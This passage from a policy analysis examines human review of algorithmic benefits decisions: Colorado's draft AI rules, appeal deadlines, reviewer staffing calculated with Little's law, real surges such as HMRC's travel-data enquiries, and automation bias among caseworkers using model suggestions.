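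Colorado's draft handled missing records differently. If an organisation had obtained personal data from somebody else and had no documents to support its accuracy, the person's statement that the data was wrong was enough to establish that it was. In a benefits office, the same rule would let a claimant win a factual point when nobody could produce the record behind the disputed data in time.

Some people would probably abuse such a rule by denying wages they had earned. The office could limit that risk by reopening the case if the record turned up later. In the June case, the rule might not have helped, because the office had a payroll file it could have cited as documentation. The reviewer would still have needed to notice the wrong digit.

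### When a stay begins and ends

In the August draft, an organisation had to stay the adverse outcome "where possible", both during a human review and while it corrected personal data used in the decision. The human review provision did not define "possible". An office can restart a weekly payment more easily than a landlord can give back a flat already let to another tenant.

A stay also needs a starting date. In the June case, the payment stopped on 2 June and the appeal arrived on 8 June. A stay that applied only from the appeal would protect later payments but not one that fell due in between. If the office ordered the stay only when it confirmed the appeal, a Colorado-style 10-day time limit could leave the claimant without income for another 10 days, or about $570 at $400 a week. The safest arrangement for a subsistence benefit is to send the notice before payments stop and continue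 them automatically if the person appeals in time.

A stay usually lapses when the reviewer upholds the decision. A claimant who finds out only when the payments stop has had no chance to plan, so the reviewer's letter should give the date of the last payment.

The stay can also limit the use of extensions. If an office may take five more business days only if it keeps paying the claimant during that time, the wait harms her less and the office has a financial reason not to extend cases without cause. Where a stay is unavailable or unsafe, a senior official could approve each extension, though that also takes staff time.

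### What stops the clock

The reviewer may sign a decision on Tuesday 29 December, within the five-day limit, and the office could accurately report a five-day service by counting to that date. If the office posts the decision that evening, the man may not read it until the new year. If the correction takes three business days, as it did in the June case, his money arrives on Monday 4 January, 17 days after he appealed.

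In Colorado, the organisation has to complete the review and give the person a response within the 45 days. Under the August draft, that response had to state whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the decision, what type of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered, and the reviewer's reasons. The reasons had to address the evidence in the case and could not just repeat how the system generally works. A letter saying that the matter was still under review would therefore not have met the deadline.

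Colorado's adopted rules also specify when companies can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The August draft listed seven factors for deciding whether a review was "commercially reasonable", including the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The organisation had to prove its case with specific evidence.

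Two parts of that test would cause trouble in a benefits office. The first is the availability of reviewers, because an agency that hires too few could use the shortage as a reason to refuse. The European Court of Human Rights does not accept a lack of staff as an excuse from states.

The other problem is that the test for rebutting the draft's presumption in favour of people denied a basic need is circular. An organisation could rebut the presumption by showing that a review "could not change" the outcome, but somebody would have to look at the merits to know that. The organisation would in effect have reviewed the case without an independent reviewer or a reasoned decision.

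### What has to happen within five days

The man's appeal counts as received on Monday 21 December, and that day does not count towards the five days. A well-run office can use the day to route the case. Someone has to recognise the email as an appeal, send the confirmation, order a stay and find a reviewer who did not make the original decision.

The reviewer needs the input data and model version used in the original decision, and the output the caseworker saw. Running the current model on current data may give a different score without showing how the first one was produced.

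This step is the most likely to stall. The reviewer can retrieve all three items in minutes if the office saved them in the case file when it made the decision, but has to request them from an outside company in the week before Christmas if they are in a supplier's logs. Colorado's August draft required developers to give organisations instructions for monitoring their systems and, as appropriate, for working out the main factors behind an output. A company that built its product on another developer's system had to pass on that developer's documents. But general documentation doesn't contain one person's score and inputs, so an agency would need a contract that also covers individual records.

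Crenshaw's objections suggest how hard this can be. The October draft required organisations to name the sources of the personal data they used, on the assumption that they knew where their suppliers had obtained it. Crenshaw called the requirement "operationally infeasible" for organisations with complex supplier relationships and said that tracing every source might be impossible for some. If even part of this is true, those organisations could not check a disputed record within five business days, and they should fix that before using the record to stop someone's income.

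The reviewer then hears the appellant, and a phone call on Wednesday may be enough for a simple dispute. The second likely cause of delay is a notice that gave no usable reason. In that case, the appellant can say only that the decision is wrong, and the reviewer has to spend the call explaining what the office thinks he did. The appellant then needs time to find evidence against that claim, probably over the holiday.

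The August draft gave examples of what counts as a reason. Citing an organisation's "internal standards or policies" would not have been specific enough, but citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would have been. Crenshaw asked the state to let organisations disclose only the categories of data behind a score, not the score itself, because people might use scores to work out how a fraud model operates. The concern has some merit for fraud detection, but a category such as "payroll data" would not have told the woman in June which wages to dispute. She needed the employer's name and the dates in the payroll entry far more than the score.

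By Thursday 24 December the reviewer should be examining the evidence, and has to choose how to examine it. Colorado's draft distinguished a system that malfunctioned from one that worked as designed but lacked important information or considered the wrong factors. In the first case, the review could consist of repairing the system and remaking the decision. In the second, it would probably mean reading the person's own evidence.

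The draft illustrated the difference with a property company whose model predicts that a tenant will not pay rent. If the company's data omits that investigators cleared the tenant of some lease violations, auditing the model would not help because it would still lack that information, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. If the data is correct and the tenant has a perfect record, the reviewer may need to audit the model. If the company cannot repair the model, the reviewer has to consider the evidence afresh.

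In another of the draft's examples, a shop's credit card model turns down a customer. The reviewer checks that the model worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and stops there. This check is quick, but it would have given the wrong answer in the payroll case, where the fraud model worked as designed but the wages in the file belonged to someone else.

Under a five-day limit, it is better to start with the claimant's evidence, because a reviewer can often decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit without finding out why the model gave a high score. This also avoids the worst delay, which is waiting for the supplier. If the supplier has not answered as the deadline nears, the reviewer can still compare the claimant's dismissal letter with the payroll entry and decide. An audit should continue afterwards, because other people may have the same problem.

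That approach does not work when the model's output is the only ground for the decision and the reviewer cannot identify any factual claim to test. The office then has no evidence that the person is ineligible, so the reviewer should normally reverse the decision instead of waiting for someone to explain the score.

The reviewer writes the decision on Monday 28 December and has Tuesday for the correction. This includes restarting the payment and fixing the wrong payroll number in the record, since the next monthly check may otherwise flag the same person again. Colorado's draft addressed this problem by letting people ask for a new decision based on their corrected data. The office should also tell any other agency to which it sent the fraud marker. These steps are simple, but the payment system may accept changes only on certain days, in which case the office needs an emergency payment or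 an earlier decision.

### The reviewer, and the ban on AI assistance

Colorado's August draft required, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The exception matters most in small offices. If only two people understand a programme, and one made the decision while the other is on leave on 24 December, the office must choose between a late review and one by the original caseworker. Offices will use the exception more often under a five-day limit than they do under a 45-day limit.

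Besides being independent, the reviewer had to understand the subject well enough given the seriousness of the outcome, and to have training in accurate and objective decision-making and in the information the system considers. Senior managers were not allowed to influence the result, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These protections make sense for an agency under pressure to cut fraud, where a reviewer who often reverses decisions may be unpopular.

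Crenshaw objected that the October version was still more prescriptive than the statute, arguing that the law requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That reading may be right, but a reviewer whose manager can punish reversals has only nominal authority, so a rule against retaliation seems a fair interpretation of the statute.

The adopted text keeps the ban on AI assistance. Staney quotes the wording as AI "may not assist" in the review, while the August draft referred to automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The difference could matter because, as the law firm Littler points out, the statutory term is not limited to AI and covers many kinds of software that employers have used for years. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, summarises the term as technology that processes personal data and generates output used to make,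 guide or assist a decision about someone.

Read literally, a ban on ADMT could stop a reviewer from using an ordinary calculator for benefit entitlements. That would slow the review without making it more independent. The CHRO Association also says that the law appears to exclude AI tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, so software that collects the case file may be allowed. Whether the ban should be stricter or looser depends on how such tools affect reviewers.

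The draft also required the organisation to keep a record of each review, including the reviewer's identity and training, time stamps, the evidence available and a written justification. The time stamps would help check a short deadline because they can show whether a decision was late or was rushed, for example if it took only three minutes.

### Whether the Colorado rules bind public agencies

Governor Jared Polis signed the underlying law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The rules under it are still not final, and xAI's lawsuit has put enforcement on hold. xAI filed the suit in April against the law that SB 26-189 later replaced (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

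Whether any of this binds a state or county benefits office is unsettled, but two examples in the August draft suggest that it might. One involved an organisation that reduces or ends someone's energy bill subsidy, and such subsidies are often public programmes. The other involved schools covered by the federal student records law, many of them public.

Other features suggest that the law was written for businesses. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill, the attorney general enforces it through the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and a violation is a deceptive trade practice. Littler says that only employers that "do business in Colorado" need to comply. The draft's example notices covered education, housing, lending, insurance and employment, but none involved a government benefits office. The law could be read to cover private companies that provide government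 services but not the agencies themselves.

A benefit claimant in Colorado should not rely on the 45 days until a court or the attorney general decides whether an agency counts as a deployer under the statute. The rules of her own programme may give her a firmer right, such as the 60-day limit for SNAP hearings.

Even if the law applies, it might not help her much. Staney reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, that organisations have 60 days to cure a violation, and that individuals gain no new right to sue. The attorney general's office also represents state agencies, so it would be awkward for it to enforce the law against them.

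### Objections to the Colorado rules

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained at the October hearing about the short time before the rules apply and about possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules, or for staged dates. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that this would not bind future enforcement. Crenshaw also complained that the department had published no figures for the cost of compliance.

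The request for time is reasonable because organisations with 45-day limits need trained reviewers and usable records on the first day, and the attorney general adopted the text only six weeks before the law takes effect. Crenshaw's alternative, staged dates, would have put human review among the first duties to apply. A public body that introduces a five-day limit would also need time to prepare, especially to renegotiate contracts with software suppliers.

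Each notice of an automated decision carries a right to ask for human review. In July, before the first draft appeared, CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that if the state required notices for routine matters, the resulting requests would "overwhelm any realistic compliance regime" and leave fewer staff for people with serious losses. CCIA expected a 30-day response period, but the state allowed 45 days for the review.

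The argument assumes too readily that notices lead to reviews, since the clock starts only when someone requests one. An organisation might send 10,000 notices and receive 200 requests. The concern is still sound, and it is stronger for a one-week limit than for a limit of 30 or 45 days, because the organisation would have much less time to move staff if requests suddenly rose. CCIA proposed a threshold that would exclude minor decisions, but "minor" is hard to define in a benefits office, where a small deduction may be most of what a family has left at the end of the month.

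Advocacy groups, by contrast, called for stronger rules. They included the Consumer Federation of America, the children's group Fairplay, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of whose lawyers testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made a more specific proposal in *Making review rights usable*, from the research website Contestability (not the Australian guidance page of the same name). Thornhill argued that people need to know the grounds of a decision and be able to investigate them before they can raise a serious objection. In the comment, Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers actually considered.

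That last request reveals a weakness in the August draft, whose list of records included the evidence "available to the reviewer". In the June case, the letter confirming the woman's dismissal was available to the caseworker, who never opened it. The draft did require the reviewer's response to list the factors considered, which might have let a careful reader notice such an omission. But an official with five days to decide could correctly complete a form that covers only what was in the file and still miss the decisive document.

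## How many reviewers a five-day limit needs

An office that plans every step of a five-day review can still miss the limit, because the reviewer may have dozens of other appeals to decide first. How long an appeal waits depends on how many are ahead of it and how many the office decides each day.

### Little's law

The basic formula for queues is Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of open cases, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive each day, and W is the average number of days a case stays open. Any two of these figures determine the third. If an office receives an average of 40 appeals a day and keeps each one open for an average of five days, it has an average of 40 × 5 = 200 open appeals.

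*A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) proved Little's law for queues that follow a stable pattern over time. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) showed that the law also holds exactly over a limited period with busy and quiet days, as in a real office.

The formula works because each open appeal adds one day of waiting for every day it stays open. Suppose a clerk counts the open appeals every evening for 20 days and finds 200 on average. That makes 4,000 days of waiting in total. If the office handled 800 appeals in that time, the average wait was five days. This calculation leaves out any waiting before the first evening or after the last, so it can understate the average wait while a backlog is growing.

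An office can average five working days per appeal and still miss a five-day limit. If nine appeals take two working days each and a tenth takes 32, the average is five, but one claimant has waited more than six weeks.

### Fourteen reviewers for 40 appeals a day

A hypothetical office receives 40 appeals each business day, and each takes two hours to review. A reviewer with six usable hours a day can decide three. The office needs at least 14 reviewers, who can decide 42 appeals a day, because 13 could decide only 39 and the backlog would grow.

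If the reviewers take appeals in the order received, a new appeal with 84 ahead of it waits two days. They can finish 5 × 42 = 210 appeals in five days, so the office can meet its limit only while the backlog stays below about 210, or 15 for each reviewer. That ceiling applies only if a reviewer can finish each file without waiting for anyone. If the limit also covers the correction, and the correction takes a day, the ceiling drops to 168. It drops by another 42 for each further day that a typical file spends waiting for a claimant or supplier.

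A 45-day limit would need the same 14 reviewers, because the office would still have to decide 40 appeals a day. But 45 days contain about 32 business days, so the backlog could reach about 1,340 appeals before any answer was late. The extra cost of a five-day limit is therefore mostly for spare capacity. When one of the 14 reviewers is ill, the office decides 39 appeals a day and falls behind. If reviewers are absent a tenth of the time, the office has to employ 16 to have 14 at work.

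### A surge of 400 appeals

Suppose a faulty model update stops payments to 400 people, who all appeal at once, on a day when the office has no backlog. The usual 40 appeals a day keep arriving, so 14 reviewers reduce the backlog by only two a day. They need 95 working days, or 19 weeks, to reduce it from 400 to 210, the most they can clear in five days. Sixteen reviewers reduce the backlog by eight a day and can clear 240 in five days, so they need only 20 working days to get back within the limit.

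| Reviewers at work | Appeals decided a day | Longest wait, in business days | Working days until new appeals are on time | Late decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42 | 9.5 | 95 | about 4,000 |
| 16 | 48 | 8.3 | 20 | 960 |
| 18 | 54 | 7.4 | 9 | about 500 |
| 20 | 60 | 6.7 | 5 | 300 |
| 27 | 81 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |

With 14 reviewers, the surge causes about ten times as many late decisions as extra appeals, nearly all of them for people the faulty update never affected. Nobody waits more than ten business days. People with a stay can bear that wait, but those without an income may not be able to.

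The first two extra reviewers prevent about 3,000 late decisions, while going from 20 reviewers to 27 prevents only 300. Employing 27 people all year for a surge that may never come would be hard to justify, but 16 looks like good value. The results also depend on how many appeals are already open when the surge arrives. With 100 open, 14 reviewers would need 145 days to recover and 16 would need about 33.

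### The temptation to check less

If the office cuts each review from two hours to 40 minutes, a reviewer can decide nine appeals a day. Five reviewers can then decide 45 a day, so the office appears not to need the other nine. If it keeps all 14, however, they can clear the surge of 400 in just over three days, within the five-day limit.

Cutting 80 minutes from each review improves the deadline statistics more cheaply than any other change, and does so at once, but wrong refusals come to light later, if at all. A reviewer might have used that time to phone the claimant or read a letter from her former employer, so losing it can seriously reduce accuracy.

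In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task, but it doesn't suggest figures. An office could work out its own by timing a sample of careful reviews before deciding how many reviewers it needs. If it starts from the budget instead, it will be under pressure to conclude that 40 minutes per review is enough.

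### Surges in US unemployment benefits

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of US unemployment payments that states made on time fell from 90% to 52%, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. Martin and colleagues give slightly different figures, probably because they use another cut-off or period. Both sets of figures cover first payments rather than appeals, but those claims also had to wait for a limited number of trained staff.

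The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024), an audit of six states, found that average staffing per state rose from 873 to 2,060 between April and June 2020. First claims in those states rose from about 1.8 million in the first quarter to 5.3 million in the second. From April 2020 to September 2021, the six states still paid only 70% of first claims within 21 days, against a federal standard of 87%, and the rate fell to 51% in the worst quarter.

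The delays outlasted the surge, as they do in the invented office. Claims in the six states fell back to about 1.9 million in the third quarter of 2020, but Ho and colleagues report that more than a third of applicants waited over a month for much of that year. Before the pandemic, 44 states and the District of Columbia paid at least 90% of claims within three weeks. By December 2020 none did, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Unemployment payments weeks late in nearly every state* (2020), and South Dakota paid only 18.8% within that time.

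Federal officials also let states move the staff who measured payment accuracy to processing claims. This gave states more people to process claims faster, but made it harder to know how many payments were wrong.

Some offices are still slow long after a surge. New York paid 93% of first claims on time just before the pandemic. Rock (2025) reports in *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’* that it paid 64% on time in the first half of 2025. The emergency programmes had ended almost four years earlier, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the only cause.

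### A surge from one data match

A surge in the UK in 2025 came from the government's own data matching. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays Child Benefit, used airline passenger records to look for parents who had left the country. The records covered only planned air journeys, so someone who cancelled a trip, or who flew out and returned by ferry, could appear to have moved abroad.

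HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and asked the parents to prove they lived in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), active enquiries rose from 1,755 to 21,769 in six weeks. The weekly totals imply that HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the last of those weeks and closed only about 320. Some of that gap was unavoidable because parents had a month to reply. But HMRC had opened another 10,000 enquiries before the replies to the first large batch were due.

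A staff shortage made the surge worse. In a pilot, experienced officials first checked payroll tax records for signs that the parent still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. Those officials were not available in time for the full launch, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. By April 2026, HMRC had found 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims to be eligible or had cleared them through a payroll check.

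These parents were answering an enquiry, which is not quite the same as appealing, and HMRC says its staff made every decision to suspend payment. But for a family without the payment, the wait for someone to read the evidence is much the same as in an appeal against an algorithmic decision.

### Pausing the model

When one fault causes a surge of appeals, the office should first stop the fault from producing more wrong decisions. Suppose the faulty update in the invented office wrongly stops 40 payments a day for ten days, and everyone affected appeals. If the office pauses the model after two days, it receives 80 extra appeals instead of 400 and, with no earlier backlog, stays below its ceiling of 210.

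HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, about two weeks after it became aware of the problem. The pause reduced its savings. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year, but estimated that the first launch saved £60 million, partly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened only 50 new cases a week and no longer suspended payments before parents had a chance to reply.

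Any agency whose own model generates the disputes can set a cap like this. A fraud team, for example, could decide how many payments to stop each week based on how many appeals its reviewers can decide within the limit. An unemployment office has less control over its workload because it cannot choose how many people lose their jobs. The ICO also suggests having a manual or partly manual process ready in case an AI system fails, although that process needs staff too.

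### Correcting every affected case at once

Pausing the model does not help people who are already waiting. If the office can identify everyone affected by the same fault, it can restore all their payments together, including payments to people who never appealed.

In August 2023, CMS, the US agency that oversees Medicaid, warned states that their automatic renewal systems might be removing children and other people despite information that they were still eligible. Three weeks later, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. If each of them had appealed and each appeal took two hours to review, the work would take about a million hours, or a year for about 750 reviewers.

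States had to pause the affected removals, reinstate everyone concerned and notify them, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS reveals states are incorrectly processing ex parte renewals* (2023) explains. States also had to use an approved workaround until they repaired their systems. Families therefore did not have to wait for the software repair to get their coverage back.

Correcting cases together is harder when the model was right about some of them. HMRC could not restore every payment without paying parents who had moved abroad. Instead, it ran a simplified payroll check on all the open enquiries, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments, 22% of those suspended. If a similar check resolved 22% of the 400 appeals in the invented office, 14 reviewers would be meeting the five-day limit again in about 50 days instead of 95.

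HMRC also let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC found 38% of the investigated matches ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot, so it may have restored some payments it should have ended. With the benefit at £27.05 a week for a first child, that risk seems better than leaving thousands of eligible families unpaid for longer.

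An office can correct cases together only if its files let it find everyone affected by the same model version and rule.

### Deciding the most urgent appeals first

The office can also review the appeals of people in hardship first. Little points out that the formula holds whatever order people are served in. If reviewers still decide 42 appeals a day, the backlog and the average wait stay the same, so everyone else waits longer.

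Suppose a fifth of all appeals in the invented office, both in the surge and afterwards, come from people who have lost their basic income. By taking these first, the office can answer them within about two days. Everyone else waits up to 12 days instead of 9.5, and the office keeps missing the five-day limit on their appeals for 115 days instead of 95. This is worthwhile if the others have a stay or can manage without the money for a while.

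But sorting the appeals also takes time. Fourteen reviewers have 84 usable hours a day, and 40 appeals take 80. That leaves six minutes per appeal for sorting, and if it takes ten, the backlog grows every day. *Long Waiting Times for Elective Hospital Care* used simulations and hospital waiting-list data to test the idea that giving some patients priority adds to waiting and wastes extra capacity, and its subtitle calls for "abandoning prioritisation". The comparison is limited because benefits appeals don't need operating theatres, but it does suggest keeping the sorting simple, perhaps with one question about whether the person's income has stopped.

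### Paying for spare reviewers

Of these remedies, only spare staff also help with ordinary absences and busy weeks. In the hypothetical office, 16 reviewers have a combined 16 hours a day left over outside a surge. They could use the time to check old decisions, which might expose a faulty rule before hundreds of people appeal.

Budgets often make this difficult. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains in *Unemployment Insurance* that federal money for running state unemployment offices depends partly on the number of claims. This funding fell from about $3.2 billion in fiscal year 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019, and states cut staff while unemployment was low. From March to May 2020, the six states GAO studied received between 10 and almost 25 times as many initial claims as a year earlier.

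No reasonable number of spare reviewers could have handled that surge. In smaller surges, however, staff who already know the work are much more useful than people hired after the backlog appears. Arizona told federal officials in its plan for the 2020 fiscal year that it had lost experienced staff and had 34 adjudicators where it needed 54. An office that short of staff can spare few people to train new ones.

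### Measures that show strain

The average wait for decided appeals is a poor warning of a surge. In the invented office, no decision is late until more than five working days after the 400 appeals arrive. The surge shows sooner in the number of open cases per reviewer, which rises to 29 on the first day, well above the 15 that the office can handle within the limit. Dividing that day's backlog by the number of appeals decided each day gives a wait of 9.5 days, which is also over the limit.

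The 90th-percentile wait is the time within which nine out of ten people get an answer. In the earlier example of ten appeals, it is two days, so it doesn't reflect the 32 days one claimant waited. The age of the oldest open case would have shown her long wait while staff could still shorten it. One very old case may have a good explanation, such as a delayed medical report, so managers should also count how many open appeals are past the limit.

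Complaint totals can be misleading. Total complaints about Child Benefit did not rise during HMRC's surge, but weekly calls from the parents under enquiry rose from 141 to 2,798 in six weeks. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time it took to restore a payment, so it is unclear whether it would have come close to meeting a five-day limit.

### The queue for cases a model cannot read

The referral rate is the share of cases that a model passes to a person because its confidence is low. A small increase in this rate can create a backlog. If a model handles 1,000 cases a day and each referral takes two hours to review, 14 reviewers can keep up with a referral rate of 4% (40 cases a day) but not 4.3% (43 cases a day).

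In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, Roney Lima do Nascimento, a mathematics educator and AI specialist, argues that these referrals can create a slow queue that averages conceal. To illustrate the design, do Nascimento describes a system in the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa that sorts incoming documents. It routes them automatically when its confidence is high, asks an official to approve its choice when confidence is medium, and leaves the rest to the usual manual process.

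Suppose every case in an office used to take five days. With a new model, 80% take one day and 20% take 15. The average falls to 3.8 days, so the office can report an improvement even though a fifth of its claimants now wait three times as long. Do Nascimento expects that group to include people with irregular incomes, unusual documents or complicated households, who may already find government hardest to deal with.

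The article gives no data on whether this has happened. A model that takes over the easy cases could also free staff to deal with the hard ones sooner, if the office keeps those staff. Referral rates and waiting times for each type of case would show which is happening, but few governments seem to collect them. The article cites an OECD finding that 35 of 36 member countries use AI somewhere in government, but only 10 report measuring its effects.

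A five-day limit on appeals does not help someone in this queue, because she has no decision to appeal. Do Nascimento proposes that agencies set a maximum age for referred cases and add staff, change the model's confidence threshold or pause the automation when cases exceed it. While a case waits, payments would normally continue and legal deadlines would pause, so that a claimant would not lose her income just because a model could not process her file.

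## What happens to review when caseworkers rely on the model

Extra reviewers help an appellant only if they examine her case for themselves. That is hard to do in five days if the office has come to depend on its model, because the file may contain very little for them to examine.

A caseworker who decides unaided usually leaves notes on what she read and why it persuaded her, but one who acts on a model's score may leave only the score. In California's version of SNAP, the notice to the household is often the only public explanation of how the county applied the rules, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). The UK may soon produce more files with no human reasoning, because its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the limits on solely automated decisions unless they use sensitive data such as health records. The law firm Shoosmiths notes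 that this removes an incentive to involve an official before the decision. The reviewer could then be the first person to look at the case, and would have to do the caseworker's job as well as her own.

The caseworker may also be out of practice. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the UK public sector, list the gradual loss of manual skills among the known effects of automation. Someone who has spent three years approving fraud scores may need an afternoon to work out a claimant's entitlement from payslips, a task that might once have taken her an hour.

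The office may have cut posts when it bought the model, expecting each case to take less time. That saving disappears on appeal, because someone has to do the work the model replaced. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, that agencies often adopt these systems for efficiency. The people who oversee them still need enough time and support to analyse and overturn the systems' decisions.

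Even a well-staffed office can miss a mistake if the reviewer sees only the data the model used. In the invented payroll case, a reviewer who runs the match again finds the same wages under the same number and gets the same high score, which looks like confirmation but adds no information. To find the mistake, she has to open the dismissal letter or call the employer.

An office in this position can review each case properly and miss the deadline, or meet the deadline by repeating the first decision.

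### All 100 appeals on time, and 32 corrected

In a hypothetical example, 100 people appeal on the same day, and the original decision was wrong in every case. In 60 cases, the reviewers accept the model's suggestion to uphold the decision without examining the case. They examine the other 40 and catch 80% of the errors, so they correct 32 decisions. The remaining 68 people lose their appeals, although all 100 get an answer on time.

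Suppose three reviewers, each with six usable hours a day, have five days to decide 100 appeals. An examined appeal takes two hours and an unexamined one takes ten minutes. In the 90 hours available, the reviewers can decide all 100 appeals if they examine only 40 of them. Examining every appeal would take 200 hours.

| Staff and method | Decided within five business days | Corrected in the end | Last decision |
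|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, 60 files unexamined | 100 | 32 | Day 5 |
| Three reviewers, every file examined | 45 | 80 | Day 12 |
| Seven reviewers, every file examined | 100 | 80 | Day 5 |

A manager who looks only at punctuality would prefer the first row to the second. The reversal rate might not reveal the problem either. In a real office, some appellants would have received the right decision the first time. If there were 100 of them and they all lost, the reversal rate would be 16% instead of the correct 50%, and the manager could take the low rate as evidence that the model works well.

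Getting reviewers to examine more files would do more good than training them to examine files better. If they caught every error in the 40 files they opened, they would still correct only 40 decisions. If they opened 70 files, they would correct 56 without getting any better at spotting errors.

The 60% is an assumption, and the true figure will vary between offices. But staff can take part in a decision without checking it, as the reversals of Michigan's staff-assisted fraud findings showed.

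### Automation bias, anchoring and justified trust

Accepting those 60 suggestions without examining them is automation bias. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Stopping the woman's payment because of another worker's wages was an error of commission. Appeals mostly expose errors of this kind, since few people appeal against a mistake in their favour.

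Anchoring is a subtler influence. It means giving too much weight to the first piece of information, even while thinking about the case. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a reviewer working alone would put an overpayment at $400, but after seeing the model's estimate of $1,000 she settles on $700. She moved $300 of the $600 between the two figures, so the weight she gave the model's estimate is 0.5. The weight would be zero if she had ignored the model and one if she had adopted its figure. An anchored reviewer may read every page in the file, so a record of how long she spent on it would not reveal the model's influence.

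Reviewers can reasonably give the model's advice some weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people should generally move their estimate about halfway towards advice that is well-intentioned and independent of that estimate. But the model's advice is not independent if the reviewer relies on the same payroll file as the model.

Caseworkers are justified in trusting a model when it is usually right about cases like the one under review, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right about those cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. Of the 50 people with wrong decisions, 40 appeal, as do 60 of the 950 people with correct ones. The model is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time among the appeals. A caseworker who has seen it succeed for months has good reason to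 trust it with new claims, but she should trust it much less if she moves to the appeals team.

*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* recommends that managers stop staff from interfering with the outputs of systems that perform substantially better than people, because human changes tend to make the results worse. That may be sound for routine processing, but in appeals it would protect the model's decisions in the cases where they are most likely to be wrong.

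UK administrative law requires officials who have discretion to exercise it themselves, and the guide says that relying uncritically on an algorithm probably breaches this duty. A reviewer who simply repeats the model's score may therefore meet the deadline with a decision that a court could set aside.

### How wrong suggestions affect caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 answered without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

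Chatbot suggestions made caseworkers more accurate on average. The control group got 49% of the questions right, while caseworkers with the best chatbots got 76%. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score to 57%.

Wrong suggestions, however, made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right, while those who saw the wrong suggestion got 18.5% right, slightly worse than random guessing. The table separates these questions by difficulty. Its last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often a chatbot would have to be right for its suggestions to do more good than harm.

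| Question | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

If a suggestion is right in only 60% of appeals, as in the invented example above, showing it would lower accuracy on easy questions from 75% to about 63%, but raise it on hard questions from 22% to about 46%. This is a problem for a five-day limit, because the simple disputes it suits best are also those in which seeing the model's answer could reduce a reviewer's accuracy most.

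The figures for easy questions are rough because they rest on only four questions. Unlike appeal reviewers, the caseworkers help people apply for many programmes and do not decide cases, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A reviewer who reads the claimant's letter has a better chance than they did of noticing a mistake.

The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. An office therefore cannot assume that its staff will notice when a model gets worse.

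Caseworkers also made the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, so they got only 65% of the hard questions correct even when every suggestion was right. An appeals reviewer with this habit might reverse correct decisions.

The suggestions did not save time either. The median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. Times on short quiz questions are weak evidence of how long a full review takes, but the result does not support cutting reviewers' posts in the expectation that a model will speed up reviews.

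### Whether time pressure makes reliance worse

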